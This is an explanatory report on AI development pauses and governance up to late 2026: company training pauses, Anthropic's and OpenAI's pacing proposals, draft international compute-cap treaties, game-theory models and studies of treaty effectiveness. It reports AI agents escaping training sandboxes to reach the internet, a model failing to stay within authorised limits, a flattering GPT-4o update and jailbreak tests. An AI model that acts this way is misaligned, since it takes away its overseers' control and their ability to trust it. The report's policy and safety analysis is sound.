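In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause whenever adequate safeguards were missing. Semafor and the newsletter Transformer reported that the company now intended to pause only if it was well ahead of its competitors. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that promises by one company made little sense while others kept advancing. Only one company can be well ahead of all the rest, so the new version can bind at most one at a time. It binds nobody in a close race, when companies have the strongest reason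 to cut corners.

### The pauses of 2026

In 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with software tools) at OpenAI and Anthropic got past the restrictions on their training or testing and reached outside systems without permission. Both companies responded by stopping part of their work.

On 18 August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for models it was preparing to release. It also shifted resources to safety, according to *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026). OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, and six days later it began releasing GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model. At the end of August Anthropic said it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations. For several weeks it had also paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments, the simulated settings in which a model practises tasks.

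In September, Altman told OpenAI's staff that he might try to coordinate a voluntary pause with rival laboratories, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). OpenAI had also stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan, but only because it was short of computing power.

OpenAI's second training pause began later that month and was broader, covering training, evaluation and any use of tools by the company's most capable models. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*, OpenAI would lift the pause once it had confirmed that the security gap behind the latest incident was closed and had tested the system further. OpenAI also decided never to resume training the model involved.

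OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted environments, and the agents found previously unknown flaws that let them reach the internet. The company repaired the flaws, tightened its network restrictions and improved its monitoring. It resumed training on 1 October after an 11-day pause, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

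OpenAI used those 11 days to learn something and act on it, but did not announce that it had resumed training until 23 October (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026). In an earlier review, METR and Redwood Research, which assess AI safety, had found other weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

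OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. Cancelling a release does not by itself stop a company from using a model internally.

### The employees' statement and Amodei's first essay

Employees of frontier AI companies had already asked for help in slowing down together. In July 2026, 1,386 of them signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The best-known signatories of the 2023 letter mostly came from outside the leading companies, but this time they included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg.

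The employees asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI research, so that the option would exist if people needed it. They did not ask for a pause. They said that every company and country is under competitive pressure not to slow down alone. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed partly because the statement would help establish common knowledge of the possible need for coordination. Managers who know that their rivals are also worried have less reason to assume that an offer to slow down would fail, but they still need a way to check that the rivals slow down as agreed.

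Amodei took up the same theme in his September essay. He gave two reasons for slowing down. AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors, and the summer's incidents had shown what a more capable group of agents might do. He proposed three steps:

1. Companies would give outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's, so that they could check safety practices from within.
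2. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress.
3. Democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. Amodei wrote that the second would need government support, because some forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult. Competition law exists largely to stop rivals from agreeing to restrict what they sell. He also wrote that pacing did not mean halting training. He believed even an extra year or two before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger, if companies spent the time on safety. Altman publicly agreed that companies should pace frontier development and promised to admit evaluators too.

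### Two proposals on 30 November

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei wrote that halting AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable". He did not want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first, and he believed that companies could build it safely. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe they could not.

He also announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model from November to January, by at least six weeks. The company wanted to align the model's behaviour more closely with human values and intentions, and to protect the model better against theft. No incident prompted the decision. Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

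Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others. It had fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. The company will also wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research that would make later models more capable, but safety research is exempt. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei presented the measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments.

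Amodei wanted the law to go further and require companies to assess risks before training or using a new frontier model internally, submit to outside tests and admit evaluators. A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors. A qualified agency would set capability thresholds that companies could not exceed without matching improvements in safety. He did not suggest values for the thresholds.

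A few hours later, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed limiting how capable superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) may become relative to people. The limits would rise as safety methods and human abilities improved, and developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. The first threshold would depend mainly on whether people could still monitor what the models were doing.

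To decide where a model stands, OpenAI suggested using perplexity alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If p₁ to p_N are the probabilities the model gave to the N words that actually came next, then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N).

A model that always gave the right word a probability of one quarter would have a perplexity of 4, and one that always gave it a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2, which is better. Pachocki admitted that the figures are hard to compare between laboratories and don't reflect improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. A company close to a limit could therefore make its models more capable without changing their perplexity.

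The two plans differ most over who would enforce them. Amodei wants legislation, while Altman and Brockman rely on standards shared among companies and do not specify an inspector, an initial limit or a penalty. Altman called their plan "a high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

### The critics and the companies' replies

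Critics say these pauses are too short to matter. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives estimates from a model of AI progress by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Delaying one pretraining run by six weeks would put off dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though the group thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The effect is small because the rest of Anthropic's research continues. Repeating the 14-day wait with every new model would put off the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay them by about two months and three and a half to five months, respectively. All of these estimates are very uncertain.

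Amodei replies that six weeks is substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. He and Lifland can both be right, because Amodei is measuring a company's position against its rivals and Lifland is measuring how much later the world reaches a given capability. If a company is four weeks ahead of its nearest rival and all its work is delayed by six weeks, it falls two weeks behind, which is a serious loss. But the rival reaches the same capability only four weeks after the leader would have, so the world has at most four more weeks before that capability exists.

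Another complaint is that outsiders cannot check the pauses. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a software engineer's commentary on techtrenches.dev, points out that Anthropic is the only source for both the original date and the new one, and alone decides when its safety work is good enough. Anthropic had disclosed the delay to investors in October, before it first sold shares to the public. The engineer accepts that something was really delayed, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risks. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz adds in his newsletter, thezvi, that Amodei does not explain how Anthropic would find out that it could no longer build AI safely. Mowshowitz also thinks that the evaluators have not received the full access the companies promised.

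OpenAI accepts part of this criticism. Altman and Brockman say that the September pause was a real competitive setback, and that OpenAI makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow similar standards. Amodei agrees that self-regulation is not enough, which is why he wants a law. All three concede that a voluntary pause depends on the judgement of the company that declares it.

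Some people also suspect that caution is good for business. Anthropic's shares rose by 15.9% on the day of the second essay, eleven days after they began trading. However, funds that track a major stock index had to buy the shares that day, so the essay may explain only part of the rise. Still, the rise suggests that investors did not see the delay as a serious loss. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, had accused the company of regulatory capture, meaning that it was using fear to get rules that would suit it. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, thought Anthropic's leaders were sincere.

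The rules could favour Anthropic even if Amodei is sincere. He would apply them only to frontier companies, which addresses the fear that they would crush small competitors. But a rich company that already works with auditors and evaluators would find compliance easier than a new challenger would. The economist Alex Tabarrok, cited in UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), argues that real regulatory capture happens slowly and mostly in private, whereas people are debating AI rules in public.

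### Withdrawing models that people already use

Withdrawing a model that people already use affects them as well as the company. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users excessively. OpenAI could do this easily because the model ran on its own computers and it still had the earlier version. A company that publishes a model for anyone to download cannot take back the copies people have made.

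On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without warning. Some users had built work routines around GPT-4o, while others used it as a companion and described its removal as a personal loss. Within about a day, Altman promised to restore it for paying subscribers. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, this time with two weeks' notice, and said that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day.

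With around 800 million weekly ChatGPT users, even 0.1% could mean hundreds of thousands of people. That percentage may also understate how many missed the model, because by then only subscribers could choose it. But those who protested were probably the most attached, so their messages are a poor guide to the typical user. The episode shows that a small group can become dependent enough on a model within about a year to make a company reverse its withdrawal. Companies can reduce the harm by giving notice and keeping the old model available for a while, much as the CFC phase-out gave users time to change their equipment.

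After the suspension of Claude Fable 5 in 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5.1 in September and Fable 5.2 on 9 November.

The main episodes compare as follows:

| Episode | Trigger | Scope | Decider | Lifting condition | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, March 2023 | GPT-4 and fear of a race | Training of anything more powerful than GPT-4 | Laboratories, or governments if they failed to act | At least six months, spent on shared safety rules | No laboratory paused |
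| ChatGPT in Italy, March 2023 | Data leak and privacy concerns | Data of people in Italy | Data protection authority | Published list of privacy changes | Service returned after four weeks |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | Fear of help with biological weapons | Release of one model | Anthropic | Tests showing limited danger | Release after almost a week of tests |
| GPT-4o, August 2025 | Launch of GPT-5 | Access through ChatGPT | OpenAI | None planned | Back within days for subscribers, retired in February 2026 |
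| OpenAI's first pause, August 2026 | Agents' unauthorised actions | Reinforcement learning for coming releases | OpenAI | Stronger safeguards, as judged by OpenAI | Two weeks, longer for the largest run |
| Anthropic's pause, summer 2026 | Agents' unauthorised actions | External cybersecurity evaluations and riskier training environments | Anthropic | Safer conditions, as judged by Anthropic | Training environments paused for several weeks |
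| OpenAI's second pause, September 2026 | Agents' unauthorised actions | Training, evaluation and tool use of top models | OpenAI | Security gap closed and further tests done | Training resumed after 11 days |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Failure to stay within authorised limits in tests | Public release | OpenAI | None announced | No release in October as planned |
| Anthropic's delay, November 2026 | No incident, but a higher safety standard | Pretraining of the next model | Anthropic | Anthropic's satisfaction with its progress | Planned start in January 2027 |

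### Government decisions

Italy's authority is the only public body in the table that stopped anything. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill covering models that cost more than $100 million to train and exceeded a certain amount of computing. It would have required developers to have a written safety plan and the ability to shut a model down completely, and barred them from releasing one that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, arguing that size and cost are a poor guide to danger because a small model can also do harm in a sensitive setting. The legislature could have overridden him with a two-thirds vote in each house but did not try.

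The veto still stands in December 2026. A year after issuing it, Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53. It requires frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but does not let the state block a release. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic wrote one framework for this law and kept its own policy separate, which suggests a company can easily treat disclosure as paperwork.

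The European Union has postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The duties were to apply from 2 August 2026, but six days before that date an amending law took effect that moved them to December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The European Commission had proposed starting the duties once technical standards were ready, with these dates as the latest possible, but the final law uses fixed dates. This makes it easier for companies to plan, but the duties will apply even if the standards are unfinished. The postponement does not cover the duties for general-purpose models, which began to apply in August 2025.

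US President Donald Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee on safety. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, and Amodei was still asking for a law two months later.

Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, had met a few days before the accord. On 25 September the US government announced that the two countries would set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and hold a regular dialogue, with another exchange due by November. China confirmed the dialogue but used a plainer name than the American "Super Intelligence Dialogue". As of December 2026, the two governments have a way to discuss dangerous AI systems but have not announced any shared limit on building them.

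## Frontier AI: proposals for an international limit and how it would end

The United States and China have started to discuss dangerous AI, and researchers have drafted limits that the two governments could adopt. An early draft, Miotti and Wasil's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), would impose a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development. It borrows from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons.

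A much longer draft followed in November 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out fifteen articles with a commentary. Scher and colleagues work for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that expects superintelligence built with present methods to end in catastrophe. They concede that governments do not yet have the political will to sign the agreement.

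### A cap on training

The draft limits how many calculations, known as floating-point operations or FLOP, a developer may use to train a model. Below 10²² FLOP, anyone could train freely. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, developers would need approval and supervision. Above 10²⁴, they could not train. Training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, so the cap is less than a tenth of that. People could keep using existing models.

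Governments can enforce such a cap because training a frontier model takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips. Anyone who owns a cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (about $500,000 for all 16 in 2025) would have to move it to a monitored facility. If each chip performs 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 16 of them would take about two weeks to reach 10²² FLOP and four years to reach 10²⁴. With today's methods, a cluster small enough to escape monitoring would therefore be too slow to train a prohibited model.

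A fixed cap on computing would still permit increasingly capable models, because methods keep improving. Each year developers need only about a third as much computing to reach the same level of capability. The draft therefore also restricts research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or much cheaper to train. Scher and colleagues call such restrictions controversial and normally a bad idea, but see no alternative. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research, so governments could check compliance partly by interviewing researchers and protecting whistleblowers.

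The United States and China would have to join first. If the United States stopped alone, Scher and colleagues think the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both stopped but ignored everyone else, another country would probably catch up within a couple of years. The two would therefore form an Executive Council, offer other states security and access to chips, and pressure those that refused. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), the council would decide unanimously, and inspectors from both countries would have to approve each supervised training run. As a last resort, any member could use cyberattacks or military strikes to disable a facility being used to try to build superintelligence.

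Keep the Future Human, an essay by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, also starts with the United States and China. Each would first have to decide independently not to build superintelligence. Aguirre would limit the computing power used to run models as well as to train them.

### Controlling the chips themselves

Under a 2026 proposal, factories would produce only chips suited to running approved models. If the chips worked as intended, their owners could not easily use them to train new models, so inspectors would have less need to monitor each one. Every country able to make advanced chips would have to take part, or those that did would lose business to those that didn't. Few countries can make them at present. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them, and only the Dutch company ASML builds the machines TSMC needs. Governments would still have to find and monitor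 the millions of ordinary AI chips already in use.

A stricter option is to stop making AI chips altogether. *Article VI AI Chip Production Monitoring*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, discusses this as a fallback if governments could not monitor production or prevent smuggling. Halting production would leave fewer chips to divert, but it would also prevent any harmless uses of new chips.

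All of these designs require governments to know where the chips are. Inspectors can check only the chips they monitor, as *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out, so they could not rule out work at a secret site. American export controls do not solve this problem. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) argues that they assume governments can verify who uses a chip after its sale, but provide no way to do so. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) expects people to get around any single point of control and recommends several layers. It is also unclear why the leading AI nations would accept verification equipment in their own chips, which *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) calls the most immediate objection.

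### The moratorium game

Many critics of a moratorium believe that each state is better off racing, whatever its rival does. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) use game theory to argue that whether this is true depends on how much each state fears losing control of superintelligence. Their paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors, including Aguirre, are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition.

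In their model, two states each choose to race or to pause. The outcome depends on five quantities:

- Δ is the capability gap, or how far one state is ahead.
- W is the winner's advantage, from 0 to 1. A state gets 1 if it wins safely and 1 − W if its rival does.
- C is the cost of uncontrolled superintelligence to each state. If C is 1, catastrophe is as bad as a safe victory is good.
- σ is uncertainty about the technology. The higher it is, the less a lead or extra speed helps a state to win.
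- s is the chance that the winner keeps control. It is 1 for a state that pauses and 0.85 for one that races, so racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe.

If a state has a probability p of winning, and the subscripts i and j refer to the state and its rival, its expected payoff is

p[sᵢ − (1 − sᵢ)C] + (1 − p)[sⱼ(1 − W) − (1 − sⱼ)C].

Suppose the two states are equally matched, with W = 1 and σ = 0.2. If both make the same choice, each has a 50% chance of winning. A state that races while its rival pauses raises its chance to 68%, leaving the rival with 32%. If C is 1, a mutual pause is worth 0.5 to each state. A state that broke the pause would get 0.68 × (0.85 − 0.15), or about 0.48, so neither has a reason to break it. The payoffs for three values of C are:

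| C | Both pause | Race while rival pauses | Pause while rival races | Both race | Stable outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.27 | 0.35 | Both race |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.22 | 0.28 | Both pause, or both race |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.02 | −0.03 | Both pause |

In this example, pausing is the better response to a rival's pause once C exceeds about 0.76. Once C exceeds about 2.16, pausing is better whatever the rival does.

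A large lead can also make agreement harder. Suppose one state is far enough ahead to win 73% of the time when both make the same choice. At C = 1, the leader does better by pausing whatever its rival does, but the state behind does better by racing, because a cautious leader gives it a chance to overtake. Since American models are generally ahead of Chinese ones, China might be harder to persuade than the United States.

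### Trust, beliefs and the end of the pause

Verification matters most when leaders fear catastrophe about as much as they want victory. If two equally matched states fear catastrophe exactly as much as they want victory (C = 1), each should pause only if it is at least 70% sure that its rival will too. If they fear catastrophe twice as much (C = 2), each needs to be only 6% sure.

In the model, both states also face the same C. If one government puts C at 0.5 and the other at 1, the first will race regardless, and the second will race too if it knows this. A moratorium therefore requires both governments to be worried and, unless they are extremely worried, each must believe the other is worried too. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that differing beliefs could change the result, but argue that concern is growing. They cite the open letter of 2023, opinion polls, President Biden's executive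 order on AI safety, and the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in Britain. But most of this evidence comes from the United States and Britain, and President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

The results are also sensitive to quantities that nobody can measure. If σ is 0.1 instead of 0.2, racing gives a bigger advantage, and the two values of C at which pausing becomes worthwhile rise from 0.76 to about 1.6 and from 2.16 to about 8.9.

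The model's value of 0.5 for a mutual pause assumes that one of the two states eventually builds superintelligence safely and that neither state loses anything by waiting. Suppose there were only a 90% chance that the pause would end this way, and that otherwise it never ended and neither state gained anything. A mutual pause would then be worth 0.45, and at C = 1 each state would do better to race. A government's willingness to join a moratorium may therefore depend on how it expects the moratorium to end.

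### Conditions for lifting a limit

In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) looked for guidance in existing treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, climate change and the ozone layer. None of them specifies when its purpose will have been achieved and it can end. Most of their exit provisions concern a single state that wants to leave.

Finke imagines that China and the members of NATO have agreed on a cap like the one Scher and colleagues propose, and would raise it in steps. He judges possible conditions for raising it by four standards. An accurate condition is met only when the danger has really fallen, even if companies or campaigners try to manipulate the result. A verifiable one leaves no doubt about whether it has been met. The other two standards are how much sovereignty a state keeps, including a way out if it changes its mind, and whether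 earlier treaties provide a successful precedent. Finke considers accuracy the most important, followed by sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. His ratings are:

| Condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal for extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
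| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A global AI development project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions to be specified later | Not rated | Not rated | High | Medium |

These are rough judgements, and Finke's own text rates the precedent for having no condition as low rather than medium.

A fixed term is easy to verify, but it expires whether or not AI has become safer. Companies that expected the limit to lapse could spend the last months preparing to train much larger models.

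Expert consensus, which Finke counts as a form of progress in preparedness, would follow the evidence more closely. A council of scientists might estimate the risk of human extinction over the next 25 years with and without the agreement. But a government that was less cautious than the council, or more worried about unemployment than extinction, might refuse to be bound by that estimate. Finke suggests that the council could instead judge whether researchers had solved a list of specific problems agreed in advance.

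Measured progress in safety can mislead, even though it seems more objective, because a system can pass one test and fail the next. Finke describes an experiment in which testers spent about 3,000 hours trying to get harmful answers from a protected AI system. Nobody succeeded on all ten test questions. When the developers opened a similar challenge to the public, several people did so within five days. A government that lifted the cap after the first test would have acted too soon.

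The right to withdraw for extraordinary events protects a state that no longer believes the agreement is in its interest. But the state itself usually decides what counts as extraordinary. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, and many other members still do not recognise its withdrawal.

### Finke's recommendation

Finke recommends a five-year cap. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing it, which would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. If members could not agree on conditions by the end of the five years, they could extend the cap by two years or let the agreement end. A state could also withdraw because of extraordinary events if it gave four months' notice.

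He chose four months because he worried about countries outside the agreement. The fastest frontier data centre so far took about that long to build, so members would have time to respond if an outsider began building one. Scher and colleagues require twelve months' notice because they worry more about the country that leaves. That country would have to spend the year giving up or disabling its large clusters and chipmaking equipment, so it could not build superintelligence afterwards.

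Finke does not recommend a particular safety test, so his plan postpones the hardest decision. He suggests that a chosen group of members might decide if they could not all agree, but does not say which members. It is also unclear what would happen after the two extra years. If extending the cap required everyone's agreement, a single government could refuse and let it expire while it was still needed, which is a risk with any automatic expiry.

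A cap on computing alone would also weaken during those five years. If the computing needed for a given capability kept falling by two thirds a year, 10²⁴ FLOP at the end would achieve as much as 243 times that amount at the start. Unless the members also restricted research, the cap could have little effect by the time they debated lifting it.

### How governments could lose the choice

Governments might decide to limit AI only after it had become impractical. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, describes 15 developments that could make restraint more difficult or prevent it altogether. He rates five as almost impossible to reverse, six as difficult and four as reversible:

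| Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult to reverse | Reversible |
|---|---|---|
| Continued algorithmic progress | Loss of track of existing chips | Subversion of chip monitoring |
| New AI methods, or gains from running models for longer | Loss of track of new chip production | Political influence of AI companies |
| Development of catastrophically dangerous models | Training spread across many small sites | States' refusal to accept verification |
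| Release of such models | Failure of research restrictions | Lack of deterrence and enforcement |
| Release of models that can survive and spread without people | Dependence on AI and public support for it | |
| | Geopolitical changes | |

These ratings are the judgement of one author, Barnett, who also co-wrote the draft agreement with Scher. He does not explain how he arrived at them, and someone else might doubt, for example, that the political influence of very rich companies is easy to reverse.

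Algorithmic progress means finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing. Estimates of the reduction range from threefold to sixtyfold a year. Even at the slowest rate, a model that needs 10²⁴ FLOP today would need less than 4 × 10²² in three years. The 16 chips in the earlier example could then train it in about eight weeks instead of four years. Governments could respond by monitoring smaller clusters, but if progress continued they would eventually have to monitor home computers. They could not withdraw a better method once it was widely known.

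Releasing a model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how it behaves, is irreversible for a similar reason. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. After thousands of people have downloaded them, no government can be sure of finding every copy. Barnett thinks even unreleased models pose a problem, because a company cannot reliably prove to a rival state that it has deleted one.

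Most released models are not catastrophically dangerous, and outsiders can study and adapt them. *The Open-Weight Paradox* argues that restricting access could undermine the safety it is supposed to protect. However, a company that withholds weights can still publish them later, which is a reason to test a very capable model thoroughly before releasing it. This reason is weaker for a model that adds little to what people can already download.

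Social dependence develops more gradually. People use AI at work and for company, armed forces build it into their plans, and investors fund data centres assuming that models will keep improving. An agreement that let people keep using existing models would avoid much of the disruption but still disappoint investors and anyone counting on a better model. Barnett rates this kind of dependence as difficult, but not almost impossible, to reverse.

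Barnett wants governments to act early because nobody knows where the point of no return is. He recommends that they track AI chips, keep chipmaking concentrated in a few places, develop ways to monitor how people use chips, and require companies to report new capabilities. These measures would cost much less than a halt. But uncertainty about a point of no return is always a reason to act now, so a government cannot use it to decide how much to spend or when it has done enough.

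### Objections to an international pause

A pause might be followed by a sudden jump in capability. The computing used to train frontier models has recently grown four- or fivefold a year. If companies kept adding chips at that rate but could not train on them, a five-year pause would end with enough capacity for training runs 1,000 to 3,000 times larger. Such a jump would resemble termination shock in solar geoengineering. Raising the cap in steps, as Finke proposes, would help, since a tenfold increase each year would spread a thousandfold jump over three years. If factories made only chips for running models, companies would also have less training capacity when the pause ended. Neither measure would help much if the agreement collapsed and everyone began racing at once.

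The strength of the objection about lost benefits depends partly on how much a pause would reduce the risk of human extinction. Scher and colleagues would still allow specialised AI, such as medical diagnosis and self-driving cars, but they accept that their plan gives up some valuable capabilities. If superintelligence would prevent a tenth of the world's roughly 60 million deaths a year, each year of delay would mean about 6 million more deaths. If the pause reduced the risk of extinction by one percentage point, it would save an expected 80 million of the people alive today, enough to justify about 13 years of delay. A reduction of a tenth of a point would justify little more than one year. Scher and colleagues put great weight on expert estimates of around a 10% chance of extinction. Someone who thinks the danger is a hundred times smaller could accept their reasoning and still reject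 a pause of several decades.

Others fear the power that governments would gain from monitoring chips and researchers. Scher and colleagues reply that the alternative is worse, because without an agreement perhaps one to ten people could control the first superintelligence. This is a strong reply if superintelligence is near and its makers can control it. But their plan would also concentrate power. States outside the Executive Council could suggest amendments, but the council could ignore them. The council would also review whether a military strike had been justified. If the usual rule of consensus applied, the United States or China could block a finding against itself.

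Countries that refuse to join are a bigger problem for an AI limit than for most treaties, because a single superintelligence built anywhere could endanger everyone. Under the draft, members would deny these countries chips and impose sanctions on them before considering force. Scher and colleagues admit that sanctions did not stop North Korea's nuclear programme. Their answer to this relies on the small number of chip suppliers and the influence of the United States and China, so it will weaken if more countries learn to make advanced chips.

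Finally, a temporary halt might become permanent. The draft agreement has no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the halt after AI safety researchers have built a record of success over several years, experts agree that their methods work, and governments have strong controls on misuse and a monitored international project to develop AI. None of these conditions has a numerical test, and major changes would need the consent of both the United States and China. Either country could therefore keep the restrictions in place after the danger had passed, perhaps because it expected to lose the race that followed. Scher and colleagues reply that governments can shorten a long halt if they learn it is unnecessary, but may be unable to recover from ending it too early. The draft requires a conference every three years to review how the agreement is working, but the restrictions would continue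 unless the council agreed to change them.

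## What studies of many treaties and abandoned technologies show

The draft agreement on superintelligence has no end date. A few well-known cases cannot show whether that is normal, or how often treaties achieve what governments want. Several researchers have therefore studied large numbers of treaties, and others have collected examples of technologies that people declined or delayed.

### Do treaties achieve their aims?

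*International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) is a meta-analysis, which combines the results of earlier studies. The researchers searched 11 databases and found 224 studies that measured a treaty's effects among 24,096 records, as Hoffman writes on the site Democracy Without Borders. Only about 82 reported their results in enough detail to combine. The analysis covered 53 treaties, according to *Do international treaties work?*, a Nautilus interview with Hoffman.

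Hoffman and colleagues found that only treaties on trade and finance consistently did what governments intended. Treaties also deal with matters such as the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, shipping and security, as York University's *Do international treaties actually work?* (2022) notes. In Hoffman's review, an effect meant a change in something measurable. *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, a published plan for a review of this kind, gives trade flows, economic growth and health as examples.

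Among the features that negotiators could change, only enforcement mechanisms, such as penalties for breaking the rules, showed promise for making other treaties work better. The treaties that succeeded seemed to work mainly through socialisation, in which governments come to accept what their peers regard as normal, and less through slow legal processes.

The enforcement result fits the Montreal Protocol, which restricted trade with non-members. But governments may accept penalties only when they already intend to comply. If so, adding penalties to another treaty might achieve little or drive states away. The overall result also has a narrower base than its publicity suggests. Poirier and Hoffman advise policymakers on the findings in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, but the findings cover only 53 of more than 250,000 international treaties, or about one in 5,000. Those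 53 are not a random sample, because researchers study treaties that interest them and for which data exist.

### Comparing the world with one that never existed

Trade treaties are unusually easy to evaluate because economists have yearly figures for trade between thousands of pairs of countries, and those countries joined agreements at different times. Treaties on the atmosphere or on weapons offer far fewer comparisons, so trade treaties may appear more successful partly because the data are better.

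Comparing a treaty's members with other countries can understate the treaty's effect if it also changes what those other countries do. Suppose members cut a pollutant by 50%. Other countries cut it by 40%, because members put pressure on them and manufacturers now sell cleaner equipment everywhere. The comparison would show an effect of only 10 percentage points. A study of the 1963 test ban would have this problem with France and China, which eventually gave up atmospheric tests without joining. Comparing members' emissions before and after a treaty can overstate its effect. If the members would have cut the pollutant by 30% anyway, that comparison would show an effect of 50 points instead of 20.

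Arms treaties are even harder to evaluate, because their main purpose is often to prevent something rare. If the risk of nuclear war were 1% a year, there would be a 74% chance of getting through 30 years without a nuclear war. If a treaty halved the annual risk, the chance would be 86%. Thirty years without a nuclear war would therefore be weak evidence that the treaty had worked, even though it had halved the risk.

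Where no suitable comparison group exists, researchers can project the earlier trend and see whether events depart from it. *Impact of the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control* did this for the 2003 tobacco treaty and found no significant change in the rate at which global cigarette consumption was already falling. However, governments had been negotiating since 1999, and some may have acted before the treaty existed, just as France and China hurried to finish their nuclear tests before the 1996 ban. In a before-and-after study, such early action is part of the old trend.

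Because of these difficulties, a failure to find an effect is weaker evidence against an environmental or arms treaty than against a trade agreement, but the difficulties don't show that such treaties work well.

### Time limits and ways out

The political scientist Barbara Koremenos has studied how governments write treaties rather than what the treaties achieve. She drew 234 agreements at random from those registered with the United Nations, dating from 1925 to 2004. They cover economics, the environment, human rights and security (Koremenos, 2019, *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*). One set of assistants recorded the problem each agreement addressed and another recorded its rules, so that knowing one would not influence judgements about the other.

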